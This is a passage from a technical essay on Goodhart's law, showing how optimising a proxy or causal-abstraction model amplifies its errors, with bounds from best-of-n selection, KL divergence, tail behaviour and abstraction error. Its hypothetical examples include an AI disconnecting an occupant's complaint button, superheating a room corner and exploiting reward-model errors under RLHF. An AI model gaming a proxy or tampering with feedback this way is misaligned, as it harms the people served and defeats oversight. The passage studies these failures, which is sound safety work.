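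A change of distribution can increase the average error, even without an optimiser. Dyer and colleagues trained surrogates for a simulated epidemic, some on runs without lockdowns and others on a mixture of runs with and without them. For the best-performing design, the surrogate trained only on runs without lockdowns was the more accurate of the two on such runs, but on the mixture its error was about 5.5 times as large. In one run it predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, but the lockdown reduced them in the full simulation.

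Averaging the predictions instead of the sizes of the errors hides even more. Xia and Bareinboim handle implementations with different effects by treating a high-level action as a mixture, weighted by how often each implementation normally occurs. In their insurance example, four in five buyers of a cheap plan at the more reputable company get a good plan, under which claims succeed with probability 0.9, and the rest get a bad one, under which the probability is 0.1. The high-level model predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which is exactly right for a customer who receives plans at those rates. This is 0.16 too low for the good plan and 0.64 too high for the bad one, but the errors cancel in the weighted average. If an AI buys the bad plan to save money, the prediction is 0.64 too high. An average meant to limit losses therefore has to use absolute errors.

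### A bound on the error after selection

How much worse than average can things get? Let q(i) be the probability of action i under the baseline distribution, the one behind the average, and let p(i) be the probability that the AI chooses it. Write ε for the average size of the error under the baseline. If selection raises no action's probability by more than a factor R, so that p(i) ≤ R × q(i) for every i, then

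expected size of error after selection = Σ p(i) |E(i)| ≤ R × Σ q(i) |E(i)| = R × ε.

This follows from one line of algebra and assumes nothing about the shape of the errors or their relation to true value. R measures optimisation pressure. It is 1 for an AI that acts like the baseline, and it grows as the AI concentrates on actions the baseline rarely produces.

Best-of-n selection is a simple way to apply a controlled amount of pressure. The AI draws n actions from the baseline and takes the one with the highest proxy score. It can choose action i only if i is among the draws, which happens with probability at most n × q(i), so R is at most n.

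In the room, the corner has a predicted net score of 7, compared with 5 for even heat, so the AI chooses the corner whenever it appears among the draws. With 20 draws, the corner appears with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The expected error is 0.18 × 10 + 0.82 × 0.1, or about 1.9, which is below the bound of 20 × 0.199 = 3.98.

| Selection | Chance of choosing the corner | Expected error | Bound on error | Expected true net value |
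|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 1% | 0.199 | 0.199 | 4.82 |
| Best of 20 | 18% | 1.90 | 3.98 | 3.46 |
| Best of 100 | 63% | 6.38 | 19.9 | −0.11 |
| Best of 500 | 99.3% | 9.93 | 19.9 | −2.95 |
| Best of all | 100% | 10 | 19.9 | −3 |

The bound stops at 19.9 because every implementation starts with a probability of 1%, and no selection can raise that more than a hundredfold.

The same inequality also guarantees a minimum expected true value. Taking the best of several draws can't lower the expected proxy score, so the expected true value is at least the baseline's average proxy score minus R × ε. The room's average predicted net score is 5.02. With 20 draws, the guaranteed minimum is 5.02 − 3.98 = 1.04, which is well below the actual 3.46 but still informative. With 100 draws, it is 5.02 − 19.9 = −14.9, which is useless because no outcome in the room is below −3.

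### Errors that nearly reach the bound

A change to the example almost closes the gap between 1.9 and the bound of 3.98, so the gap doesn't show that the bound is too pessimistic. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely implementations, of which 9,999 have no error. The remaining one has an error of 1,990, perhaps because it starts a fire that destroys the building, and it has the highest proxy score. The average error is again 0.199. The best of 20 draws is the disastrous implementation about 0.2% of the time, so the expected error is 3.976, a tenth of a percent below the bound. An AI that searches all 10,000 implementations will choose the disastrous one, and its error of 1,990 exactly equals the bound for a search of that size.

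This construction works for any average error ε and any larger loss L. One action has probability ε/L and error L, and every other action has no error. A small average error alone therefore guarantees nothing about an AI that searches every action. If value has a limited range, as comfort does on a scale from 0 to 10, that range caps the loss, and the cap doesn't depend on the average error.

R also grows very quickly when actions are whole plans. A ten-step plan with ten options at each step has ten billion versions. An AI that settles on one of them has raised its probability ten-billionfold compared with a uniform baseline, so the average error would have to be below one ten-billionth to keep the bound below 1.

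### What light tails add

The disastrous example puts all of its error into a single rare action. If very large errors are much rarer than that, selection does less damage. To make use of this, a finer measure of optimisation pressure helps. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the baseline is

KL = Σ p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) ).

The KL divergence is the average, over the actions the AI takes, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed their probability. It is zero when the AI behaves like the baseline, and it never exceeds log R. For best-of-n selection among actions with no tied scores, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, which give units of nats, this is 2.0 nats for 20 draws and 12.8 nats for a million.

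The second ingredient is that the errors are sub-Gaussian. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses the standard definition, in which a quantity is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number λ, the average of exp(λ × deviation from the mean) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). A normal distribution satisfies this, with σ equal to its standard deviation. Informally, extreme values of a sub-Gaussian quantity are at least as rare as those of a normal one.

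*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) derives the resulting bound for the rewards of a language model, and the same steps apply to errors. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, a general fact about KL divergence, implies that for any positive λ

λ × (rise in expected error) ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2.

Dividing by λ leaves KL/λ + λσ²/2 on the right. This is smallest when λ = √(2 KL)/σ, and substituting that value gives

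expected error after selection ≤ average error + σ × √(2 KL).

After selection from a million draws, the bound based on R allows the error to grow a millionfold, while the sub-Gaussian bound allows it to rise by only about 5.1σ. That is close to the increase for normal errors, where an AI that picked the largest of a million would raise the expected error by about 4.9σ.

σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. Any error with a limited range, including the room's, is sub-Gaussian for some σ. The room's errors have a standard deviation of about 1, but the smallest σ that meets the definition is about 3.2, because it has to allow for the corner. With that value, the formula allows an expected error of 10.0 under full optimisation, almost exactly what occurs. Someone who tested 50 random implementations would miss the corner about 60% of the time, and would then see no variation in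 the error and estimate σ as zero.

A limit on error is also not enough to tell whether optimisation helps, because light tails limit the gain in true value in the same way. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) splits the effect of best-of-n selection into a gain in true reward that rises with the KL divergence and a loss from errors in the proxy. The strongest selection is best if the proxy has no errors, but an intermediate strength is best if it does.

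When value and error are independent and both normal, the variance formula implies that true value makes up a fixed share of any score on average, so a higher score always means higher expected value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a broader version. If value has no upper limit, and the error is independent of value and has a tail that falls off faster than any exponential, then demanding ever higher proxy scores raises expected value without limit.

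### What heavy tails take away

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than exponentially as x grows. Formally, that probability multiplied by e^(tx) grows without limit for every positive t. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme rather than both being fairly large.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, an AI can make its expected proxy score arbitrarily high while keeping its KL divergence from the baseline arbitrarily close to zero. It can do this by acting normally almost always and, very rarely, taking an action with an enormous error.

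Suppose that under the baseline, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x of at least 1. Its standard deviation is about 0.87. The AI follows the baseline 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise samples from the baseline restricted to actions whose error exceeds a million. Those actions have a total baseline probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and an average error of 1.5 million, so the expected error rises by 1,500. The KL divergence is only about 0.034 nats, because a huge increase in the probability of a few actions adds little to the divergence if the AI still takes them rarely. At the same divergence, the expected value of a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation could rise by at most 0.22. If the AI instead samples from actions with errors above a trillion, once in a hundred million times, the expected error rises by 15,000 and the divergence drops below a millionth of a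 nat.

Optimisation raises the score without raising value. If value is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps expected value close to the baseline's average. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, although in their theorem value ends up near the baseline rather than below it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots, developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, which is a learned predictor of human judgments. They subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty can't ensure that the language model stays where the reward model is accurate, as people had hoped it would.

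The theorem proves that such behaviour exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues concede that with a fixed penalty, the score and the divergence will more likely grow together, so value could grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on the divergence, though their argument here is informal. An AI can use the divergence it is allowed to give better answers, exploit errors more often, or exploit larger errors. Once the score is large, sacrificing quality to reach larger errors raises the score more than exploiting errors less often to reach them, so they expect value to end up near the baseline.

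The failure can also occur when optimization pressure is measured by a selection threshold instead of KL divergence. Suppose an AI accepts any action whose proxy score exceeds the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the accepted actions returns to the baseline average as the threshold rises. This happens because the AI selects almost entirely for error when the threshold is high.

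### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

A real AI stops optimising before it reaches that limit, so what happens along the way matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring fraction of options changes as that fraction shrinks. The correlation can fall to zero, which makes further optimisation of the proxy useless (weak Goodhart), or become negative, which makes further optimisation harmful (strong Goodhart).

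Suppose a goal's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an independent error has a mean of 0.01. If the error has an exponential distribution, the average goal value rises to 0.99 as the AI becomes more selective, then stays there. This is because the exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that once an error has passed a threshold, the expected excess is the same wherever the threshold was. The average error is a reliable guide in this case, since even unlimited selection leaves the average goal value only about 0.01 below its maximum.

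If the error instead follows a power law, so that the probability of a large error falls as a fixed power of its size, the average goal value rises at first and then falls back to 0.5, the value of a random choice. An option with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass a high threshold than an option with a high goal value does. Under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error is likely to exceed it. Among the options that pass, the worst therefore tend to have the highest scores.

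El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rough rule for a bounded goal with power-law errors. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9 over all options, selecting less than the top 49% may become counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, which is excellent by ordinary standards, the limit is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule is harsh because the goal is bounded and the error isn't. When the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. The correlation among the top options approaches 1 if the goal's tail is heavier and eventually turns negative if the error's is, though sometimes only under very strong selection. In one numerical example, where the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, harm begins only when the AI selects about one option in four million. For log-normal errors, simulations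 suggest that the average goal value may rise, fall and rise again, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that the computations may be unreliable.

The correlation test misleadingly puts normal distributions in the weak regime, even though value keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore classifies outcomes by what happens to the goal. The regime is benign if the correlation vanishes but the goal still approaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal approaches its minimum. By these definitions, the power-law example is weak because it ends at 0.5.

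### Errors that depend on value

Most of these results assume that error is independent of value. Without that assumption, light tails are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for actions worth between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The proxy is unbiased at every level of value, and all the tails are light. But very high scores come almost entirely from actions in that range, because only they have errors. As the score increases, the limit of the average value therefore can't exceed 1, whereas with independent errors the average would rise without bound.

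Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the case in which goal and error are jointly normal but correlated. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average goal value is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If the goal varies more than the error, a + c is always positive, so the goal rises with the threshold. This is why they conclude that dependence doesn't change the benign character of the light-tailed case. But that conclusion depends largely on the condition on the variances. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4. Every extra unit of proxy score then reduces value by a quarter of a unit, without limit, though neither distribution has a heavy tail. This happens when the map's errors are larger than the differences in value and the map overestimates bad outcomes in particular.

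When errors have heavy tails, maximising a proxy can do unlimited damage even if the errors meet strict conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, yet maximising the proxy drives the expected goal toward minus infinity. This happens because the errors have slightly heavier tails where the goal is worse, so the highest proxy scores come mostly from those cases. Checking the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

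A lighter tail can be worse than a heavier one. In the other example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to zero. Selecting for higher scores drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error has the lighter tail, because large errors are then more closely tied to a goal near zero. If the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x², the average goal among options whose score exceeds 10 is about 0.01. If it falls as 1/x⁴, the average is about 0.0001.

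### Which tail does an abstraction's error have?

The errors that Beckers and colleagues define never have heavy tails in the strict sense, because their models have finitely many states and so there is a largest error. Kwa and colleagues face the same problem with language models, which accept only finitely many inputs. They call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. For an abstraction, the practical question is whether a few rare implementations have errors far larger than the rest.

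An AI that plans in the human's model assigns the same predicted value to every implementation of a high-level intervention, so the error of each implementation is a constant minus its true value. Error and value therefore have a correlation of exactly −1, and the independence assumption fails. The upper tail of the error is the mirror image of the lower tail of value, so how much the map can overestimate an implementation depends only on how bad that implementation can be.

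El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that something similar is common, and that a measure may have no long tail of its own while the goal and the error both do. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible but consider it unusual and don't expect it in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's view fits the choice among implementations better, because the prediction is constant, and so has no tail, while the tails of value and error mirror each other exactly. Kwa and colleagues mention capping the proxy score to rule out unlimited gains, but that wouldn't help here because the score is already limited and the damage is in the outcome. They similarly warn that a stock-trading agent whose designers clip its rewards to a fixed range has no incentive to take huge losses into account.

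How large the error gets in the rare bad implementations depends on how it arises. If it is the sum of many small, independent errors, such as slightly wrong readings from 20 air cells, it will be close to normally distributed. Feedback can make the error far larger, because each step amplifies the error from the step before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to power laws in financial markets and networks, and argue that any algorithm that changes its own environment may be subject to power-law errors.

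El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommender system. Its users' stated preferences drift toward whatever they have already seen, and the designer's model is correct except that it underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 random versions of the algorithm, predicted and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the version with the highest predicted score had a true score of 986, so one wrong parameter in the causal model lost 98% of the achievable value. They acknowledge that the example is artificial. Its scoring formula also gives very high scores to near-perfect matches, which probably accounts for part of the heavy tail.

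The few direct measurements concern reward models, not causal abstractions. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from one language model with an open-source reward model and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best input 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of divergence and raised reward by about 0.02, so they found no sign of a tail heavy enough to exploit. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Light tails also did not prevent the decline in true performance that other researchers have measured under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues attribute that decline to dependence between error and value.

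*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know the tail in advance, because that would require a formal statement of the true goal. It also argues that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. The first claim is sound for human values as a whole, though engineers can sometimes bound a narrow quantity such as room temperature. The second goes beyond the evidence, because a tail can be unknown without being heavy. Still, when an AI chooses among implementations, error and value are certain to be dependent and the tail is usually unknown, so the only guarantee left is the one based on R. That guarantee allows an expected error of up to a million times the average when an AI takes the best of a million plans.

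## Is a worst-case error bound enough?

Even when the map's average error is small, an AI can search out the few actions for which the map is badly wrong. A limit on the largest error guarantees that there are no such actions to find, however hard the AI searches. How useful this guarantee is depends on what the limit covers.

### The two-epsilon theorem

Suppose the proxy score of every available action lies within ε of the action's true value, so that the error E(i) is always between −ε and ε. By the regret inequality, the regret is at most E(î) − E(i*). The chosen action's error is at most ε and the best action's error is at least −ε, so

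V(i*) − V(î) ≤ ε − (−ε) = 2ε.

If the map's estimate of comfort is never off by more than half a point, the AI loses at most one point, whether it compares ten actions or a trillion. A real agent may not find the highest-scoring action, but if its choice scores within δ of the maximum, the same steps show that its regret is at most 2ε + δ. A more thorough search makes δ smaller, so optimisation pressure strengthens this guarantee, though it weakens one based on average error.

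No multiple of ε smaller than 2ε would bound the regret in every case. Suppose there are two actions, worth 10 and 8, and the map scores both at 9. Then ε is 1, but an AI that picks the worse action loses 2. The regret is often smaller than 2ε, because it can't exceed the spread of the errors. If the map overestimates every action by between 0.4 and 0.5, then ε is 0.5 but the regret is at most 0.1.

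The theorem also covers an AI with a side goal. If the AI maximises P(i) + S(i), where S is something people don't value, the regret is at most 2ε + S(î) − S(i*). A side goal that only breaks ties adds nothing to the bound, and one that can shift the score by up to 3 points adds at most 3.

The theorem holds for the room at 21 degrees, but its bound is too loose to be useful. The largest error is 10, so the bound on regret is 20, while the best and worst options differ by only 7.9. If the superheated corner were not available, every error would be 0.1 and the regret would be zero.

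### The version for causal abstractions

*Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop et al., 2024) proves a version of this result for causal models. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions and receives a random reward each time. In the causal version, each action is an intervention on a causal model, and the reward is one of the model's variables. The paper uses an abstraction to link two such problems, one detailed and one coarse. For example, two departments of a company might model the same advertising campaign with different variables.

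Because the rewards are random, the paper compares whole distributions of reward, using the Wasserstein 2-distance. This pairs the outcomes of one distribution with those of the other so as to keep the gaps small, then takes the root mean square of the gaps. The averages of two distributions never differ by more than this distance. The bound uses two quantities:

- The interventional consistency error, e, is the largest distance, over all low-level actions, between the translated reward distribution and the one that the high-level model predicts.
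- The reward discrepancy, s, is the largest distance, over all low-level actions, between the actual reward distribution and its translation.

Let μ(a) be the expected reward of a low-level action a, and μ′(ω(a)) the expected reward that the high-level model predicts for its counterpart. Proposition 4.1 states that

|μ(a) − μ′(ω(a))| ≤ e + s.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Translating the reward changes its average by at most s, and replacing the translated result with the high-level prediction changes it by at most e. These bounds are the worst-case form of the earlier split of an AI's error into translation error (s) and consistency error (e).

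The two-epsilon theorem now applies with ε = e + s. An AI that picks the best intervention in the human's model, and then any implementation of it, has regret of at most 2(e + s). In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) prove that, in the other direction, the high-level counterpart of the best low-level action is within 2(e + s) of the best high-level action. They use this bound to screen options efficiently.

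Lemma 5.4 of Zennaro and colleagues gives a condition for no loss. If e + s is at most half the gap between the best action and the next best, the best action's counterpart is also the best in the high-level model. The condition must actually be that e + s is below half the gap, because at exactly half the two actions can tie. For example, if the best action is worth 10 and the next best 8, an error of 1 could bring both to 9. Below half the gap, the AI can also use any implementation of the best high-level intervention. Any two differ in expected reward by at most 2(e + s), which is less than the gap, so all of them must be optimal.

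The same fact limits how often the bound can be small. Spreading the heat evenly and superheating one corner implement the same intervention but differ by 9.9 in comfort, so e + s must be at least 4.95, however well someone tunes the human's model. The worst-case bound can be small only if no available implementation is much worse than the others.

### Exact abstractions that mislead

Methods for learning abstractions often minimise the consistency error e alone, but an abstraction with e = 0 can still be unsafe to plan with. Zennaro and colleagues give an example with two treatments and an outcome worth 1 or 0. Treatment 0 produces the good outcome with probability 0.62, and treatment 1 with probability 0.38. The high-level model has the same probabilities, but the abstraction swaps the labels, so treatment 0 becomes high-level treatment 1 and the good outcome becomes the high-level bad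 one.

Giving treatment 0 and translating the result yields a high-level good outcome with probability 0.38. Translating treatment 0 first gives high-level treatment 1, which has the same probability of a good outcome in the high-level model, so the consistency error is zero. But an AI that plans in the high-level model picks high-level treatment 0, whose only implementation is the worse treatment, and its regret is 0.24. The problem shows up in the reward discrepancy, which is 0.49, far above the 0.12 that Lemma 5.4 would allow.

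Zennaro and colleagues consider such perfect symmetry unlikely in practice, and it disappears if the map must keep outcomes in order of value. Their other counterexample keeps that order. It has three outcomes, which can stand for death, mild symptoms and full health. The first treatment leads to them with probabilities 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, and the second with 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. Suppose the human's model records only whether the patient is fully healthy. It predicts 40% for the first treatment and 45% for the second. Both predictions are exactly right, but the AI chooses the second treatment because its prediction is higher, and that treatment kills 45% of patients instead of 25%. If the outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10, the first treatment is worth 7.15 on average and the second 5.4.

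Even with an exact abstraction, tampering can count as success. Suppose τ computes comfort from complaints, and the AI disconnects the occupant's complaint button. The room can still have any temperature, but τ now always gives a comfort of 10. Under the rule of Beckers and Halpern, which derives ω from τ, disconnecting the button therefore counts as the high-level intervention "set comfort to 10". The human's model and the translated result both give a comfort of 10, so the consistency error is zero even if the occupant is freezing.

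In the extreme case, a high-level model has no consistency error because it carries no information. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) gives the example of a laboratory that has a detailed model of smoking and lung cancer and considers two simpler ones. One relates smoking to a health index and has a consistency error of about 0.385. The other is a singleton model, which has an error of zero. It has only one state, so every intervention leads to that state whether its result is predicted before or after translating to the high-level model, and no prediction can be wrong. Zennaro et al. therefore propose measuring information loss separately, by translating an intervention to the high-level model, predicting its result there and translating that result back to the detailed model.

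A value bound also reveals the flaw in the empty model, which is that an AI planning with it gives every action the same score. If true comfort ranges from 0 to 10, the best constant score is 5 and the largest error is 5. The two-epsilon theorem then allows a regret of up to 10, which is the whole range.

### From states to value

Definition 3.2 of Beckers and colleagues measures error as a distance between high-level states, so a bound on that distance limits the error in value only if there is a limit on how fast value changes with the state. For example, if comfort changes by at most 2 points per degree, a temperature error of half a degree causes an error in comfort of at most 1 point.

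Sometimes there is no such limit. In an empty building whose pipes burst when they freeze, a half-degree error does almost no harm at 15 degrees but can cause a flood near zero. An AI that saves energy has a reason to keep the pipes just above freezing, because according to the human's model that is the plan that uses the least energy while keeping them intact. If the model predicts 0.1 degrees and is half a degree too high, the pipes are at −0.4. Optimising under a threshold tends to move the plan close to the threshold, where small errors in the state matter most.

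Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, make the dependence explicit for an agent that acts repeatedly. The agent discounts the future, so a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one, where γ is a number below 1. For any policy, meaning a rule that assigns actions to states, the predicted value differs from the actual value by at most

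(J_R + γ × L × J_D) / (1 − γ).

Over all states and actions, J_R is the largest error in the predicted reward, and J_D is the largest distance between the predicted and actual next abstract states. L is the most that the policy's value can change per unit of distance. If J_R and J_D are both 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the bound is 0.19 when L is 1 and 9.1 when L is 100. If the reward per step is at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 10, so the second bound is nearly worthless even though the map is just as accurate. L can be large even when immediate rewards vary smoothly, because it depends on everything that happens later, and small differences between states may grow over time.

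A bound can instead compare the probabilities of the next states, not the distances between them. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, 2024) does this for agents that plan with skills such as "move north". Its bound needs no L, but multiplies the error in the probabilities by the highest value that any state can have. Because the bound ignores distance, it can treat a small error in the predicted state like a large one. If the world is deterministic and the model predicts 20.9 degrees instead of 21, the two distributions don't overlap, and the bound allows the largest possible loss.

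### Every action the AI can take

The two-epsilon theorem requires the bound to hold for every action the AI might choose. In the bandit paper, Zennaro and colleagues assume that every low-level action has a high-level counterpart, but this often fails in practice. Like the forced vote, holding one of the room's 20 air cells at 300 degrees has no counterpart, because the other 19 cells can still be at any temperature. The consistency error is undefined for an action without a counterpart, so the action can't affect the maximum.

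An AI that plans in the human's model can't choose such an action, but an AI that plans in its own model can, because it can score the result with τ alone. Suppose the hot cell makes the occupant pass out, which τ again wrongly translates as a comfort of 10. The AI then prefers the hot cell to even heat, and its regret is 9.9. If every action with a counterpart has an error of at most 0.1, someone who checked only those actions would have promised a regret of at most 0.2. For this kind of AI, the bound needs to cover the translation error in every outcome that any available action can cause.

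The bound must also cover combinations of actions. Sealing the windows and lighting a gas stove both help keep a room warm, and each may be tolerable alone, but together they can poison the occupant. An AI that controls 30 on-off switches can make only 30 single changes, but it can set the switches in more than a billion ways. A bound for the single changes implies nothing about the combinations unless the effects are known to add up. The set of actions can also grow, as when an AI designs a new kind of heater.

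One remedy is to confine the AI to the actions the bound covers. The theorem then holds again, but only for regret measured against the best covered action, and only if the AI cannot take any other action.

### Actions that depend on context

A bound may cover every action and still fail for an AI that sees the context before it acts. Suppose a building has 100 heating ducts, and each morning exactly one is blocked, with every duct equally likely. Intervention i heats the building through duct i. The human's model predicts a comfort of 10 for every duct, which is correct unless that duct is blocked and the actual comfort is 0.

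Each intervention is wrong by 10 in one context out of 100, so its expected error is 0.1. By the two-epsilon theorem, an AI that must commit to a duct in advance has an expected regret of at most 0.2. An AI that can see which duct is blocked still plans in the human's model, so it treats all ducts as equally comfortable and chooses the cheapest. If an open duct costs 1 to run and a blocked one costs 0.99 because its fan moves less air, the AI picks the blocked duct every morning. The true net value is then 0 − 0.99 = −0.99 instead of 10 − 1 = 9, so the regret is 9.99 every day.

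The 0.1 is an average over contexts, as in Definition 4.4 of Beckers and colleagues. For a policy π, which chooses action π(u) in context u, the expected error satisfies

average over u of |E(u, π(u))| ≤ average over u of maxᵢ |E(u, i)| ≤ N × ε,

where N is the number of interventions and ε bounds the expected error of each one. The last step holds because the largest of N errors is never more than their sum. With N = 100 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10, and the AI in the example reaches it exactly.

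A better human model may not help. Suppose the model includes the risk of a blockage, and for every duct predicts a comfort of 10 with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01. These predictions match the actual distributions exactly, so both the consistency error and the reward discrepancy of Zennaro and colleagues are zero. The AI still chooses the blocked duct each morning. This is consistent with their proposition, because their paper assumes that the agent receives no information before it acts. Two actions can have the same outcome distribution even though they fail on different days, and an AI that knows the day can choose the action that fails on it.

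Taking the largest error over all contexts, as Definition 3.2 does, solves this problem, but it is stricter than necessary. One can apply the two-epsilon theorem separately in each context and then average the results, which gives

expected regret ≤ 2 × average over u of maxᵢ |E(u, i)|.

If a duct is blocked on only one morning in 1,000, this bound is 2 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02. Averaging over contexts is safe if the maximum over actions is taken first, because contexts are by definition outside the AI's control. The states the AI meets later in a long plan are not outside its control, because its earlier actions help determine them.

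### Errors that compound over time

A map can be almost perfect at each step and still give a poor forecast of a long plan. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, state the standard result, often called the simulation lemma, for an agent that acts for H steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each. A state map groups the detailed states into blocks, and two numbers describe its error:

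- η_R is the largest difference in reward between two states in the same block under the same action.
- η_P is the largest difference in where two such states lead, measured by adding up the differences in the probability of each next block.

For any policy that depends only on the block, the value predicted by the coarse model differs from the actual value by at most

H × η_R + ½ × H² × η_P.

The first term adds one reward error per step. The other term is quadratic in H because a wrong transition can lose all the remaining reward. When h steps are left after the current one, the transition error adds at most h × η_P, and summing this over h from 0 to H − 1 gives a little less than ½H² × η_P.

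The same limit applies to the gap between the highest value in the coarse model and the highest actual value. An AI that plans in the coarse model therefore has regret of at most twice the limit, even compared with an agent that sees every detail. An AI that plans in an accurate model of its own makes no transition errors. If it scores each step through a map with a translation error of at most η, its total error is at most H × η, which grows only linearly with the number of steps. The table sets η_R, η_P and η to 0.001.

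| Steps | Highest possible total reward | Regret bound, planning in the human's model | Regret bound, planning in the AI's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,002 | 2 |

The guarantee for planning in the human's model is worthless over 1,000 steps, and discounting the future gives similar results. In the bound of Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, errors of 0.001 in the reward and the transition probabilities allow a gap of 10 out of a possible 100 when γ is 0.99, and 1,000 out of a possible 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Their theorem also requires small errors in every state, but their training method reduces the average error over the states in the data.

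Kandemir and Çelikok show that the growth with H² is real and not an artefact of a pessimistic proof. They construct a problem in which the map merges two states, A and B, whose correct actions are opposite. Only the correct action can lead to a permanently rewarding state, and it does so with probability η_P/2. After each failure the agent lands in A or B with equal probability and cannot tell which from its observations, so it acts correctly half the time, whatever its strategy.

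With 100 steps and η_P = 0.02, an agent that can tell A from B has a 1% chance of success at each step and earns about 36.0 on average. An agent that sees the world through the map has a 0.5% chance and earns about 20.8. In general, Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the loss in this construction is at least 1/32 of the simulation lemma's limit. Experience doesn't reduce this loss, so the total grows in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent that sees the detailed states can learn the right actions, and its average loss per attempt falls toward zero. A coarse map can still be better early on, because it leaves fewer states to explore.

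This lower bound applies only to agents that see the state through the map, so it covers an AI only if the AI is confined to the human's model. An AI that plans in its own model can tell A from B. The table gives a much smaller bound for such an AI, but that bound holds only if a plan's value is the sum of its steps' values and the translation error stays below 0.001 in every state the AI could steer the world into.

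## Can a worst-case bound be established?

The two-epsilon theorem limits an AI's regret only if someone knows the map's largest error. Engineers can measure the error for the actions they try, but the theorem requires an error limit that also holds for every action they haven't tried.

### Random testing

Suppose engineers try n randomly chosen implementations and none fails. If a fraction p of all implementations fail, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the engineers can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

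Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in a series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can conclude only that the risk is probably below 1%.

In the room at 21 degrees, 30 successful trials would put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate. The actual rate is 1%, so 30 independent trials miss the superheated corner about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). The engineers' bound would be correct, but the AI could still choose the corner.

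Selection also raises the number of trials needed. An AI that takes the best of m random draws fails at most m times as often as a single draw. For its risk of failure to stay below 1% when m is a million, the baseline rate must be below one in 100 million, and showing that takes about 300 million trials without a failure. Dyer and colleagues tested their epidemic surrogates on 1,000 simulated runs, which could at best show that the failure rate was below 0.3%.

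The rule of three gives no information about how bad a failure would be. Thirty trials would most likely look the same if the rare implementation burned the building down. Engineers who measure the size of the error in each trial can do somewhat better, because an estimate of the average error limits how common large errors are. For a complex simulation it is often impossible to compute the error itself, so Dyer and colleagues prove a limit based on cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the surrogate predicts the simulation's outcomes, which one can estimate from samples:

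chance of an error of at least x ≤ average cross-entropy ÷ x.

Cross-entropy is the surrogate's error plus the randomness of the outcomes, so the limit can be very loose. If each outcome is as random as a coin toss, a perfect surrogate still has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and the formula only limits the chance of an error of 1 or more to 69%.

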